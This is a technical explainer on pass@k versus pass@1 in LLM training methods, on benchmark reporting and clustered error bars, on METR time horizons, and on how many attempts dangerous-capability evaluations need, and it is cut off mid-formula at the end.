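Ordinary RLVR weights the same $\nabla p$ by 1 for every problem, so pass@k training differs only in how much weight it gives each problem. At $k=16$, a problem with a success rate of 0.01 has a weight of 13.8 and one with a success rate of 0.5 has a weight of 0.0005, so the harder problem counts about 28,000 times as much. Compared with ordinary RLVR, this setting gives more weight to problems the model solves less than about 17% of the time and less weight to the rest.

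A large weight helps only if there is a correct response to reinforce. With a success rate of 0.01, all 16 responses in a group are wrong 85% of the time, and the group then receives no reward.

### How pass@1 can fall

On any single problem, pass@k and pass@1 never conflict, because their gradients point in the same direction. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show how a conflict can still arise once the gradients are averaged over many problems. For each problem $x$, they compute an agreement score,

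$$a(x) = \nabla p_x \cdot \nabla\,\text{pass@}1,$$

where pass@1 is the average over all problems. The score is positive if a small training step that helps with problem $x$ also raises average pass@1, and negative if it lowers it. A small step toward higher pass@k lowers pass@1 exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[k(1-p_x)^{k-1}\,a(x)\big] < 0.$$

Without the weights, this average would equal the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, so it could not be negative. Pass@1 therefore falls only if improving on some problems lowers average performance and those problems get enough of the weight. Hard problems don't lower pass@1 if learning them also improves performance on the rest.

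Barakat and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that chooses between two answers. Two problems look almost the same to the model but have opposite answers, and it solves one 86% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Training for pass@10 gives the easy problem a weight of about 0.0000002 and the hard one a weight of 3.9. One large training step raises average pass@10 from 83% to 95% but lowers average pass@1 from 48% to 46%.

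To look for the same conflict in real models, the team measured gradients for two distilled reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They kept only the MATH problems that a model solved very often or very rarely, which left 464 easy problems and 86 hard ones for the 8-billion-parameter model. The average agreement score was positive for both models but became negative when the team applied the pass@k weights. The test was deliberately harsh because it excluded all problems of medium difficulty and used only the final layer's gradients.

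The team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8, in five separate runs of 500 steps. On 500 unseen MATH problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The trade-off worsened during training. In the first half, pass@8 rose 1.2 points and pass@1 fell 0.9. In the second half, pass@8 rose 0.4 points and pass@1 fell 1.5. The pass@1 and pass@8 gradients were slightly aligned at the start and increasingly opposed later, as the theory predicts.

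This result is a literal trade of consistency for a higher ceiling, but the trade is small and was found in one small model on one benchmark. Barakat and colleagues compare each run only with its own starting point, so the result doesn't show how pass@1 would have changed under ordinary RLVR. They add that Walder and Karkhanis had already seen pass@1 fall on programming tasks while pass@k rose substantially. Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the weights or reducing them for problems that conflict with the average, but they have not tested either.

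A developer can also use many attempts during training to improve the single attempt. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, fine-tuned models on their own correct answers to problems they had failed with greedy decoding but solved within eight samples. On LogiQA 2.0, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 50.3% to 62.6%. Training on the same number of correct answers drawn at random from all the problems the model had solved raised its accuracy to 60.3%. Qwen2.5-7B hardly improved, because sampling recovered few of its failures. The experiments measure greedy accuracy after training, so they don't show what happened to the ceiling.

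### Choosing different preference pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes the training pairs. DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO samples a pool of responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and sets aside a top group and a bottom group. The preferred response is the most unusual one in the top group, and the rejected response is the most ordinary one in the bottom group. A response can count as unusual because it has a low probability under the model, contains rare words, or is picked out as different by another language model. A setting $\rho$ controls the size of the groups. At $\rho = 0$ the method is ordinary DPO, and a larger $\rho$ accepts lower-scoring responses for the sake of variety.

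In one test, researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person with a first name, birthplace and job, in a fixed format. Before training, the model used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each model and counted the different names, birthplaces and jobs as a share of valid replies.

| Model | Different attributes | Valid replies | Reward-model score |
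|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

DPO and DivPO both fixed the format, but DPO removed most of the starting model's variety, while DivPO more than doubled it. DivPO's gain is probably larger than it looks, because the share of different names tends to fall as the number of valid replies grows, and the starting model produced fewer than half as many valid replies as DivPO.

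The gain was less clear on a task where quality varies by degree. When the models listed five keywords for a story, DivPO with $\rho = 30\%$ was 74.6% more diverse than DPO and scored 6.4% lower. The same reward model chose the training pairs and judged the results, which may inflate both methods' scores. The original Llama then wrote full stories from the keywords. Compared with stories from Llama's own keywords, those from DivPO's were slightly better but less varied at $\rho = 10\%$, and more varied but slightly worse at $\rho = 30\%$. Neither task has a verifier, so the extra variety can't be translated into a higher ceiling.

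### Separate settings for spread and for fit

In a method called Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues split the single setting $\beta$ into two, one for the spread of the responses and one for their fit to the reference model. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

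where $\alpha$ rewards entropy and $\beta$ rewards responses that are likely under the reference. Ordinary DPO is the case $\alpha = \beta$. At the optimum, the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole responses. If 60% of people prefer an answer, the reference is indifferent and $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives that answer 98% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$, 88% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 60% at $\alpha = 1$.

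With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method combined quality and diversity better than DPO with a raised sampling temperature on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It beat every sampling method on only six of the nine. These methods included min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top candidate, so a simple filter can capture part of the benefit without retraining.

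With 128 attempts at the hardest GSM8K problems, the method solved 10% more than ordinary DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. It needed only 84 attempts to match ordinary DPO's result with 128. But the hardest problems are only part of a sample of 200, so the 4% gap may reflect just a few problems.

In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) used a different form of the same loss, mostly to make the model's output distribution less spread out. They also trained a Mistral 7B model, with three random seeds per setting.

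| Ratio α/β | GSM8K | HumanEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 26.4% | 28.8% | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8% | 30.7% | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8% | 29.6% | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7% | 27.8% | 0.98 |

A slightly lower ratio improved both scores, although the GSM8K differences are within the variation between seeds. The entropy figures apply at temperature 1. The more concentrated models also lost less accuracy at higher temperatures, so their answers could be more varied than the DPO model's at the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On GSM8K, they generally had a higher pass@k than DPO even when the team varied the temperature for both. On HumanEval, a ratio of 1.1 did better than DPO with more than 100 attempts.

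The two teams seem to recommend opposite settings for GSM8K because Slocum and colleagues found that extra spread helped only on hard problems, while Omura and colleagues averaged over the whole test, which consists mostly of problems that a model can solve within a few attempts. The right amount of spread therefore depends on how hard the problems are and how many attempts the user can make.

### Three changes to RLVR

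Most remedies for RLVR change how the model learns from problems it rarely solves or nearly always solves. Zhou proposes per-problem base anchoring, in which the frozen base model first tries each training problem eight times. Problems with at least one correct attempt get the usual GRPO update. For the rest, a KL penalty holds the model close to the base model to preserve any rare correct solutions. The test is deliberately crude, and a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting the penalty, while a problem it can't solve at all always gets it. The penalty has to start early because it uses the current model's samples and can't bring back a solution that has stopped appearing.

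Chen and colleagues make nearly the opposite choice in Bayesian Boundary Gating, which concentrates training on the problems with the fewest correct responses. The method averages the pass@k weight, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, over the values of the success rate $p$ that are plausible given the number of correct responses out of eight. With $k=16$, a problem with no correct responses gets a weight of 6.0. One correct response lowers the weight to 2.1, two to 0.66 and three to 0.19, and problems with four or more get no update. Each wrong response gets a fixed penalty of −1, so problems with no correct responses still change the model.

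*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) changes the update rather than the choice of problems, by adapting sharpness-aware minimization. Every fifth or tenth step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that hurts performance most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. The paper's analysis suggests that it also slows the growth of common correct responses relative to rare ones.

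The table shows each method's difference from GRPO in percentage points. "Five math sets" means the average over MATH-500, AMC23 and three years of AIME.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base anchoring | Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH | higher | higher |
| Boundary Gating | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | −1.9 | +3.6 |
| Boundary Gating | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | −0.9 | +16.6 |
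| Flat-RLVR | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Five math sets | −0.4 | +2.5 |
| Flat-RLVR | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Five math sets | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Flat-RLVR | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Five math sets | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| Flat-RLVR | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | MBPP (code) | −2.2 | +4.0 |

All of these models are small, and those used for the *Flat-RLVR* results have at most 3 billion parameters. Zhou reports gains on both measures across three random seeds. Boundary Gating's 16.6-point gain on AIME is five problems out of 30. Its results on OlympiadBench and Minerva are more encouraging, because it kept the base model's pass@256 while raising pass@1 by 9 and 13 points, respectively.

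The mathematics results for *Flat-RLVR* are weak. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the confidence intervals for pass@256 overlap, and nearly all of the gain comes from the three AIME sets, which have 30 problems each. The baseline was also poor. After GRPO, that model scored 34.6% on MATH-500, whereas the instruction-tuned version scored 70% in Barakat and colleagues' experiment before they trained it. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain part of this gap. The result on code is clearer, but the method traded single-attempt accuracy for a higher ceiling. The extra gradient added only 0.4 seconds to a 90-second training step.

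### What temperature can restore

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more varied answers from a finished model, and it works well when the answer is a single token. If tuning has left a minority answer with a 2% probability, a temperature of 2 raises it to 12.5%. But an answer with a probability of two in a billion billion would rise only to about one in a billion. Zhou expects that a higher temperature can't recover a correct solution once training has made its probability almost zero. Temperature also never changes which token is most likely, so it can't correct a model that ranks the wrong token first.

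A higher temperature also causes problems in longer responses, because it raises the chance of a mistake at every token. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99% and a thousand unsuitable ones share the other 1%. At a temperature of 1.4, the chance of picking an unsuitable token rises from 1% to 21%, and the model then has to continue from its mistake. In Slocum and colleagues' example at this temperature, a story about a doctor breaks down into fragments of code. When Lanchantin and colleagues changed the temperature in the task of inventing people, quality fell sharply.

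Slocum and colleagues avoid much of this damage by training for spread over whole responses, which keeps better responses more likely than worse ones. Their model never produced mostly nonsense, even with $\alpha$ at eleven times $\beta$, probably in part because training was incomplete. Nonsensical texts vastly outnumber sensible ones, so a fully optimized model with a very large $\alpha$ would also produce a lot of nonsense.

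### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead. Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, ask the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. A model that nearly always gives the same joke when asked for one can still write a varied list when asked for five. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over an ordinary prompt, and more capable models benefited more.

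Asking a model to list five responses in one reply needs no training and no access to the model's probabilities, so it also works with commercial models. A program can then pick from the list at random, which helps if the model is better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. The reply is longer, though, and the user may throw most of it away. Each response depends on the ones before it, so the five are not independent attempts and the usual formula for pass@k doesn't apply to them. Getting more varied jokes this way is also not evidence that the model can solve more mathematics problems.

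### Does any method beat a well-tuned baseline?

GRPO run to the end of a fixed schedule is a weak baseline at large $k$, because much of the drop in pass@256 comes late in training, when pass@1 has almost stopped rising. A run stopped earlier is a fairer baseline. Chen and colleagues tested early stopping with a version of RLVR that discourages wrong responses more strongly than it reinforces correct ones, which their own method also builds on. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent.

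| Benchmark | Stopped after 5 epochs | Stopped after 10 epochs | Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.0 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| Minerva | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.6 / 78.3 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 10.2 / 56.7 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Boundary Gating matched or beat the five-epoch model on both measures on every benchmark. Compared with the ten-epoch model, it had a higher pass@256 on every benchmark and a pass@1 at most half a point lower. This is the most detailed evidence that a method can improve both, but the margins are small, the scores have no error bars, and all the models were trained on one set of about 7,500 problems. The method also generates responses to problems that it then leaves out of the update, so it needs more sampling for each training step.

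Early stopping provides much of the benefit and saves computation. On Minerva, the five-epoch model kept most of the gain in pass@1, and its pass@256 was only 1.5 points below the base model's. A developer who cares mainly about single attempts has little reason to go further, since GRPO had the highest pass@1 on three of the four benchmarks and nearly the highest on Minerva.

Zhou's anchoring may do better still, as it raised both measures over GRPO. But both models followed the same training schedule, so GRPO might have caught up at large $k$ if it had stopped sooner. Anchoring also requires a copy of the base model to compute the penalty, and eight extra attempts by the base model at each training problem every 100 steps. For preference tuning, the nearest equivalent is Omura and colleagues' result on GSM8K, where a slightly more concentrated model did better than DPO on one attempt and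 on many. Their method needs no extra computation per run, but the developer has to train several models to find the best setting, which differed between GSM8K and code.

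## Which numbers to report in a capability claim

The choice between pass@1 and pass@256 can decide which of two training methods looks better. It can also make one finished model look mediocre or excellent. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each of 100 problems. It solves 40 of them on 90% of attempts. It solves another 30 on 40% of attempts, with its wrong answers scattered. On 20 more, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. It never solves the last 10. All four of these scores are then true:

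| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 52% |
| Most common of 64 answers (majority vote) | 70% |
| Answer picked by an imperfect scorer (best-of-64) | 80% |
| Any correct answer among 64 (pass@64) | 90% |

The scorer in this example accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, then picks at random from what it accepted. More attempts would not raise its score above 80%, because the ratio of right to wrong answers among those it accepts would stay the same. A user can reproduce only the first two scores with the model alone.

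### Attempts and effort behind recent headlines

Headline scores in 2026 seem to be mostly single-attempt scores. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports averages over five trials unless noted. Averaging makes the estimate of pass@1 more precise without crediting the model for its best attempt. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The results table uses the single-attempt figure. OpenAI gives no majority-vote or best-of-n scores there, but it also doesn't state how many runs it averaged.

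Developers now have more freedom to choose the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. Digital Applied reports that Fable 5 scored roughly 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on FrontierCode Diamond, a coding benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% to 6% at every setting. With more effort, a model can try several approaches and discard the bad ones before it answers, so a single attempt may include some of the searching that a user would otherwise do with repeated attempts.

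Anthropic's default for Fable 5 was maximum effort, whereas OpenAI reports the best score from any effort setting ("the maximum at any effort"). The two scores can differ for the same model. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 did worse at Max than at the cheaper Xhigh setting on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. A task cost $44.70 on average at Max and $6.72 at High, so one attempt at Max cost more than six at High.

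Reporting the best score from several settings also favors lucky scores. If five settings are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A developer can avoid this by first choosing the setting on a separate set of problems, or by publishing the score at every setting.

Effort settings also complicate comparisons between companies. In Anthropic's comparison on FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at Xhigh and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at Medium. Part of that gap could come from the different settings. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists cost and time with the score, which is 65 on the company's index, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task.

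Limits on turns can affect a score as much as effort does. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test of 20 recent software vulnerabilities with each attempt limited to 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits.

Some scores don't come from the model a customer would use. When OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of health questions, Claude Opus 5 answered the ones Fable refused. For ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, OpenAI took Fable's scores from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Using Mythos makes sense for measuring what the underlying model can do, but it overstates what a Fable customer can get.

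### "Usually does", "can do" and "learned to do"

These scores can support three different claims: that a model usually does something, that it can do it, or that training taught it to.

A claim that a model "usually" solves a task should report pass@1 at the settings people will use. Astra's 88.0% on SRE-Bench is good evidence that it usually solves tasks of that kind, at least at the effort setting where it scored best. But an average can hide large differences between tasks, as with GPT-4o in customer service. Sol solved 55.9% of the same SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved 96% within four. A user with a particular task in mind therefore needs success rates for similar tasks.

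One verified success is enough to show that a model can do something. During one of OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Pass@k also shows how many attempts such a success takes. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder. Six failures in six attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence, which is why the number of attempts matters so much in evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

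Anyone claiming that training taught the model something needs to compare it with the starting model. Astra beat Sol by 32 points on SRE-Bench, but OpenAI credits Astra's progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, so the gap can't show what any one of them contributed. To isolate one stage, researchers have to measure pass@k curves just before and just after it, on problems that were not in the training data.

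The starting model also needs a fair chance:

- **Prompt.** Worked examples alone nearly doubled a base model's GSM8K score in Du and colleagues' tests. Without them, most of that difference would have looked like something training had taught.
- **Temperature.** The best temperature for one attempt is usually too low for a hundred. Each model needs its own setting for each $k$, chosen on separate problems.
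- **Token budget.** A model that runs out of tokens before it answers will fail however well it reasons. Equal numbers of attempts can also have very different costs. If the trained model writes 8,000 tokens per attempt and the starting model writes 2,000, then 64 attempts by the first cost as much as 256 by the second.

If the trained model stays ahead at every tested $k$, and also when both models get the same total number of tokens, training has made it practical to find solutions that were previously too rare to use. If the curves meet, training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed, which can be very useful but is a different claim.

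### Error bars over problems and attempts

A test with 30 problems and 32 attempts at each produces 960 results, but they are not 960 independent pieces of evidence, because all the attempts at a problem share its difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which take this kind of dependence into account. With the same number of attempts at every problem, the calculation is short. Average the attempts at each problem to get $s_i$, and treat the $n$ averages as the data:

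$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

Suppose the model always solves half of the 30 problems and never solves the other half. Treating the 960 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while clustering them by problem gives about 9 points. More attempts would not reduce the clustered error, because all the uncertainty comes from which problems happened to be on the test.

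In general, with $K$ attempts at each problem and a success rate $p$ that varies between problems, the squared standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nK}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of problems, and the second comes from random variation between attempts. A claim about these 30 problems needs only the second term, but a claim about competition mathematics in general needs both. Only a larger set of problems can shrink the first term.

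Related questions, such as several about the same passage, belong in one cluster too. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. It also warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. The library compares models question by question, which removes much of the noise from varying question difficulty because both models answer the same questions.

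The same method works for pass@k, with each problem's estimated pass@k in place of $s_i$. Drawing more than $k$ attempts per problem makes each estimate less noisy. With exactly 64 attempts, a problem's estimated pass@64 can only be 0 or 1. With 256 attempts, four of them correct, the estimate is 69%. Extra attempts can't make up for having too few problems, though.

### A gap of one problem

Whether training appears to improve a model can depend on which numbers are reported. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) compared Qwen3-14B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model and does not expand what it can do.

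The test had 30 problems, and pass@64 fell from 20 problems to 19. The trained model solved none of the 10 problems that the starting model had missed, and it failed one that the starting model had solved. Each pass@64 score has a standard error of almost 9 points. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces the standard error of the difference from about 12 points to 3.3, the same size as the drop.

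A single changed problem can't show whether the model got better or worse, since chance alone would make it a loss half the time. If the starting model's true success rate on the lost problem was one in 64, an unchanged model would fail all 64 new attempts more than a third of the time. Six losses and no gains would be reasonable evidence of a real decline, since if gains and losses were equally likely, all six changes would go the same way only 3% of the time. At Verma's rate of one loss per 30 problems, observing six losses would take about 180 problems.

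The rise in pass@1 is also less certain than it looks. Even if it is calculated from all 64 attempts per problem, random variation between attempts gives the difference a standard error of up to 1.6 points.

Verma acknowledges that 30 problems don't give a tight confidence interval and calls the result decisive only for this particular setup. Cancelling a longer training run because of it may have been a sensible way to save money, but the data are also compatible with a small gain in the ceiling. The result agrees with the larger studies of mathematics, which are much better evidence for the crossover.

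In another test of the same checkpoint, Verma let both models write out long reasoning on AIME problems. The average score fell from 45.8% before training (four random seeds) to 22.2% after it (three seeds). The variation between seeds gives the difference a standard error of about 3 points, so luck in sampling can't explain the drop. But the drop comes from one trained checkpoint, and another run of the same recipe might lose more or less. Qwen3-14B is also a tuned model that can already reason at length, so neither comparison shows what reinforcement learning would do to a base model.

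### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, states the reliability level as part of the score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, not that it works for two hours.

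METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages their successful times. The model then makes six independent runs at each task. METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to human time $t$, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big),$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve reaches 80%.

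The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records that METR measured horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% for GPT-5, a leading model in August 2025. Extending that curve would give about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

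Even the 50% figure combines consistent failure on some tasks with inconsistent results on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, it would succeed in all six runs on 34% of the tasks and at least once on 66%.

The tasks are now too easy to measure newer models' time horizons precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times are estimates. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR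 (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on its abilities.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

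Time horizons also depend on the statistical model used to estimate them. METR (2026) found that correcting one modeling mistake shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A small change in success rate could therefore shift a model's 80% horizon by many minutes if it falls in that range, as GPT-5's does.

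*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human task times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend across models is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon.

A horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, with clear goals and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the estimates are not METR's own measurements of those models, but a reliability level means little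 without a description of the tasks.

### What to include in a report

- The number of attempts and the method of choosing an answer, which moved the score from 52% to 90% in the hypothetical test.
- The effort setting, how the developer chose it, and the cost per task. Fable 5's score nearly tripled between low and maximum effort.
- The tools, safeguards and limits on turns or tokens, since Sol's score doubled when it ran into fewer limits.
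- The spread of success rates across tasks, because GPT-5's 50% included tasks it always solved and tasks it always failed.
- The number of problems and a standard error clustered by problem. Ignoring the clusters turned an error of 9 points into 1.6.
- For a comparison of two models, the number of problems that only one of them solved. In Verma's test, that number was one.
- For a claim about what training taught, the starting model's pass@k curve with a suitable prompt, temperature and token budget. Worked examples alone nearly doubled one base model's score.
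- For a time horizon, the reliability level, the confidence interval and the kind of task. GPT-5's horizon was more than five times as long at 50% as at 80%.

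## How many attempts a dangerous-capability evaluation should allow

Developers and governments test models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. These evaluations are meant to put an upper bound on what a determined user could get from a model. The model's average behavior matters less, because such a user can keep trying after a failure. An evaluation should therefore allow at least as many attempts as that user could make. Showing that the user would probably fail takes about 58 times as many attempts as the user could make, which is rarely practical. Evaluators therefore also forecast from smaller samples and try to make each attempt as strong as possible.

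### What twenty failures rule out

Suppose a model completes a harmful task on 2% of attempts. An evaluator who tries once will almost certainly see it fail. A user who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, since $1-0.98^{50} = 0.64$.

If an evaluator makes 20 attempts and they all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, which is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^{20} = 0.05$. At that rate, a user with 50 attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 2% takes 149 failures in a row.

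Even 149 failures without a success would not be very reassuring, because the true success rate could still be just under 2%, which would give the user with 50 attempts a better-than-even chance. To be 95% confident that this user has at most a 5% chance of success, the evaluator has to rule out any rate above about 0.1%, which takes roughly 2,900 failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt on its cybersecurity tasks when the limit is 50 million tokens. At that price, 2,900 attempts would cost $29,000 per task.

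### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right measure of risk when the user loses little from a failed attempt and can recognize a success. For example, someone looking for a software flaw on their own computer loses only tokens when an attempt fails, and can easily tell when one has worked.

Pass@k overstates the risk when failures make further attempts harder. An attack on a live network may alert its defenders, and a failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and weeks of work. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of ending the effort, the user has at most a 17% chance of succeeding, however many attempts they plan.

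Pass@k also overstates the risk if the user can't tell which answer is right. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MATH problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when majority voting or a reward model chose the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A novice who asks for help with an unfamiliar procedure may be no better at choosing, so a single-attempt or majority-vote score is a better estimate of what they could achieve. For an expert who can check the answers, pass@k is closer.

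Some scores credit a model with more than it achieved in any single attempt. ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, counts every intermediate step a model reaches in any of five attempts. If one attempt completes the first half of the steps and another completes the second half, the model gets credit for both halves, although it never connected them. A skilled user might connect them, but a novice probably couldn't.

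### More attempts or longer ones?

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them for many short attempts or a few long ones, and short attempts can miss an ability entirely. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On that evidence, fifty attempts of 2.5 million tokens each would all fail, even though they would use 125 million tokens in total.

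Token limits can also distort the apparent rate of progress. One recent model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

Longer attempts are not always the better use of tokens, though. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. One long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If the model had a 5% chance on every task in a short attempt, 25 short attempts would solve 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for one long attempt. But 25 short attempts would still solve only 5% if the model could solve only the same 5% of tasks each time. The average success rate for short attempts is 5%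 in both cases, so evaluators need results for each task at several token limits.

The best choice also depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that letting a model submit repeatedly helped on most of them, while the value of longer attempts and parallel attempts varied. AISI found that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

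Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the first of these studies, suggests reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt and a 2% success rate, a success costs $500 on average. Evaluators can compare that figure with an attacker's likely budget and use it to help choose a token limit. Cost per success is high when attempts stop too early, falls as the limit rises, and rises again once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

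### Forecasting success over many attempts

Since thousands of attempts at every task are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to predict pass@k at large k from fewer samples. Brown and colleagues found that it often grows in a regular way. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, for example, solved 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite in one attempt and 56% within 250. For most of the models and tasks they tested, the growth was close to

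$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b},$$

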